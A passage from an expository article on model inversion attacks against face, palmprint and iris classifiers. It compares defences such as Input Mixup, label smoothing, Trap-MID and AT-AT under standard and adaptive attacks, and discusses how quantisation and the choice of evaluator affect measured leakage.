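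Zhang and colleagues recommend Input Mixup because it avoids this problem. It cut attack accuracy from 85.93% to 10.93% and made the network less confident about strangers, while lowering the network's own accuracy by 1.75 points. Across two face datasets, two network designs and two attacks, Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the eight combinations. Positive label smoothing also softens the labels but leaves the photographs unchanged, and it gave no protection (attack accuracy was 86.27%), so blending the photographs seems to be essential.

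However, the second attack builds on Plug and Play, and both used the default loss. The search had smaller gradients against the network trained with Mixup than against the ordinary network, and it stayed further from the target. This would happen if Mixup had removed information about faces, but also if the attack's settings did not suit a network trained on blended images.

### A different loss and larger steps

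Smith and colleagues tested whether such settings matter. They made two changes to Plug and Play and ran it on networks trained in 13 different ways, leaving the networks and the generator unchanged. They raised the learning rate, which controls the size of each step, from 0.005 to 0.05, and replaced the default loss with either ordinary cross-entropy or cross-entropy with negatively smoothed labels.

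Negatively smoothed labels help the attacker for the same reason they make a network overconfident. They change the derivative with respect to the target's logit from p_c − 1, which is almost zero at high scores, to p_c − y_c. With α = −0.05 and 530 people, y_c is about 1.05, so at a score of 0.9999 the derivative is about −0.05, or 500 times as large as with ordinary cross-entropy. The loss therefore keeps pushing the target's logit up after the score has reached its maximum.

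Adaptive attacks are attacks that take the defence into account. The next table compares the standard attack on ResNet-152 networks with the most successful of three versions (the standard attack itself and two altered ones). Trap-MID is a defence that plants a hidden pattern for each person, so that the search finds the pattern instead of the face.

| Training | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, best of three | CelebA, standard | CelebA, best of three |
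|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| BiDO | 75.4% | 87.6% | 36.2% | 52.1% |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 70.4% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% | 28.1% | 51.3% |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Input Mixup | 48.8% | 90.6% | 25.6% | 66.8% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The altered attacks did better on 25 of the 26 combinations of network and face collection. On FaceScrub, leaving out AT-AT, measured leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 (BiDO) to 6.59 (negative label smoothing). The undefended network also leaked more than the standard attack had shown, so earlier studies had compared defences with a baseline that was too low. Negative label smoothing still gave some protection, with leakage of 69.2% against 96.9% for the undefended network, but far less than the standard attack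 suggested. FaceNet distances support this, as the average distance from the private photographs fell from 1.217 to 0.796, about the same as the standard attack reached on the undefended network (0.806).

An earlier result had suggested that negative smoothing leaves the information in place. In 2023, Struppek and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference to BREP-MI, the attack that uses only labels. They suggested this was because smoothing changes the scores, which BREP-MI never uses. They had also tried other losses and higher learning rates with Plug and Play, but not together, so they missed the combination that worked. Tran and colleagues had tested MIDRE against an attacker who knows about the erasing, and it remained effective.

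The two changes do not strengthen every attack. When Smith and colleagues applied them to IF-GMI on FaceScrub, results improved for only three of the 13 networks. Attack accuracy on the negatively smoothed network rose from 8.7% to 53.2%, but on the ordinary network it fell from 97.6% to at best 90.8%. An attacker would therefore have to try several settings, and a developer trying to rule out leakage would have to test at least as many.

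AT-AT, which deliberately trains a network to rely on features that people cannot see, was the only case on FaceScrub where the changes did not help. Its low figure is more credible because these attacks did not raise it, but another search might still do better.

### Two different Mixup networks

Attack accuracy against Mixup was 10.93% in one study and up to 90.6% in the other, both on FaceScrub with a ResNet-152, but the two networks learned from very different blends. Mixup draws the share of the first photograph at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where a larger α makes even blends more common. (This α is unrelated to label smoothing.) Smith and colleagues used α = 0.4, which puts the share between 25% and 75% in about 29% of cases, while Zhang and colleagues used α = 2.5, which does so in about 75%.

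The adaptive result shows that mild Mixup gives little protection, but a more heavily mixed network might not leak 90.6% of its faces. The two networks already differed under the standard attack, at 48.8% and 10.93%, and strong blending may have removed something that mild blending leaves in place.

Even so, 10.93% is weak evidence of privacy. Zhang and colleagues did not try another loss or a higher learning rate, and these changes almost doubled attack accuracy on the milder network. The obvious next experiment is to run the adaptive attacks on a network trained with α = 2.5.

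### When rounding blocks the gradient

A search can fail even more completely if the attacker's software cannot compute a useful gradient. Liu and Zhu (2026) studied this problem in *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*. Quantisation stores a network's weights and intermediate values at lower precision to save memory and computation. With steps of 0.1, for example, 0.32 and 0.33 both become 0.3. A small change to the input usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero.

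Liu and Zhu quantised palmprint classifiers to 8 bits and ran a white-box generator attack on them. On a vision transformer, the gradient was zero at each of the 20 updates they recorded. On a ResNet-50, the software could not compute a gradient. A developer who ran only this attack might conclude that 8-bit storage prevents inversion.

Attacks that need no gradient gave different results. Liu and Zhu used a reinforcement-learning attack, which uses the target model's scores, and BREP-MI, which uses only its labels. They counted an attack as successful when both the target model and a separate evaluator classified the image as the intended palm.

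| Precision of the palmprint classifier | Classifier accuracy | Success with scores | Success with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.01% | 54% | 20% |
| 8 bits | 98.03% | 40% | 30% |
| 6 bits | 98.03% | 28% | 18% |
| 4 bits | 60.10% | 32% | 20% |

There were only 50 palms, so each accounts for two percentage points and small differences mean little. Still, the label-only attack was at least as successful at 8 bits as at full precision. On FaceScrub, 4-bit storage lowered the score-based attack's success only from 57.92% to 53.58%. On irises, the attack's success fell much further, from 90.67% to 34.00%, but the classifier's accuracy also fell, from 95.20% to 21.33%.

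A white-box attacker could probably get around the zero gradient too. Liu and Zhu tune their own quantised networks by replacing the derivative of the rounding step with a smooth approximation, and an attacker with the weights could try the same.

### A second evaluator for the same faces

The choice of evaluator can also make a classifier look more private than it is. Smith and colleagues trained a second evaluator to withstand adversarial changes and ran both evaluators on the same reconstructions. The standard evaluator was 96.9% accurate on real FaceScrub photographs and the adversarially trained one was 93.3% accurate, but the two often disagreed on reconstructions from the standard attack.

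| Target network (FaceScrub) | Standard evaluator | Adversarially trained evaluator | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| Adversarially trained, changes up to 0.01 | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| Adversarially trained, changes up to 0.031 | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| MIDRE | 45.6% | 34.3% | 0.891 |
| Negative label smoothing | 10.5% | 6.9% | 1.217 |

The more robust of the two adversarially trained networks leaked about half as much as the ordinary one according to the standard evaluator, but almost twice as much according to the other. Smith and colleagues argue that a standard evaluator's score can fail to reflect visible facial structure and can rise because of patterns that people cannot see. The drop from 82.3% to 46.3% for the ordinary network fits both this argument and Ho and colleagues' finding that standard evaluators accept many faces that do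 not look like the target.

But the new evaluator may have its own bias. It was trained on the same people and by the same method as the adversarially trained targets, so it may share their mistakes. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth, and no people judged the faces. FaceNet, which was trained on other photographs, gives fairly similar distances for the three networks in the first rows of the table. These distances suggest that the standard evaluator understates leakage from adversarially trained networks, but they do not support the claim that such networks leak twice as much as an ordinary one.

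### Predicting leakage without an attack

If every attack gives only a lower bound on risk, developers would benefit from a measure that does not depend on a particular attack. Torp and colleagues' formula predicts attack accuracy from a classifier's accuracy on unaltered and slightly altered images. When Smith and colleagues applied the formula to 32 networks trained in other ways, its pseudo-R² fell from 0.952 to 0.317.

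They then fitted the same kind of formula to 16 networks that were either undefended or trained with MID, BiDO or TL-DMI. They tested it on the 32 others, which included networks that used negative label smoothing, MIDRE, Trap-MID, Mixup and adversarial training. Torp and colleagues supplied most of the 16 networks used for fitting.

| How leakage was measured | Pseudo-R² on the 32 other networks | Typical error |
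|---|---|---|
| Standard attack, standard evaluator | 0.598 | 28 points |
| Best of three attacks, standard evaluator | 0.655 | 21 points |
| Standard attack, adversarially trained evaluator | 0.701 | 16 points |
| Best of three attacks, adversarially trained evaluator | 0.740 | 16 points |

The formula therefore predicted leakage better when the attacks were stronger, which suggests that some defences had looked like exceptions only because the standard attack failed on them. Part of the improvement depends on accepting the new evaluator, because eight of the 32 networks were adversarially trained and their scores changed most. The formula's typical error of 16 points is also too large for it to replace an attack when a developer is deciding whether a particular classifier is safe to publish.

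Smith and colleagues ask whether any practical defence can reduce leakage without making the classifier easier to fool, and the heavily mixed network is a candidate. Its accuracy was 75.6% when an adversary could change each pixel value by up to 0.0005, compared with 84.7% for the ordinary network and zero for AT-AT. If its leakage stayed near 11% under adaptive attacks, it would be a clear exception to the trade-off.
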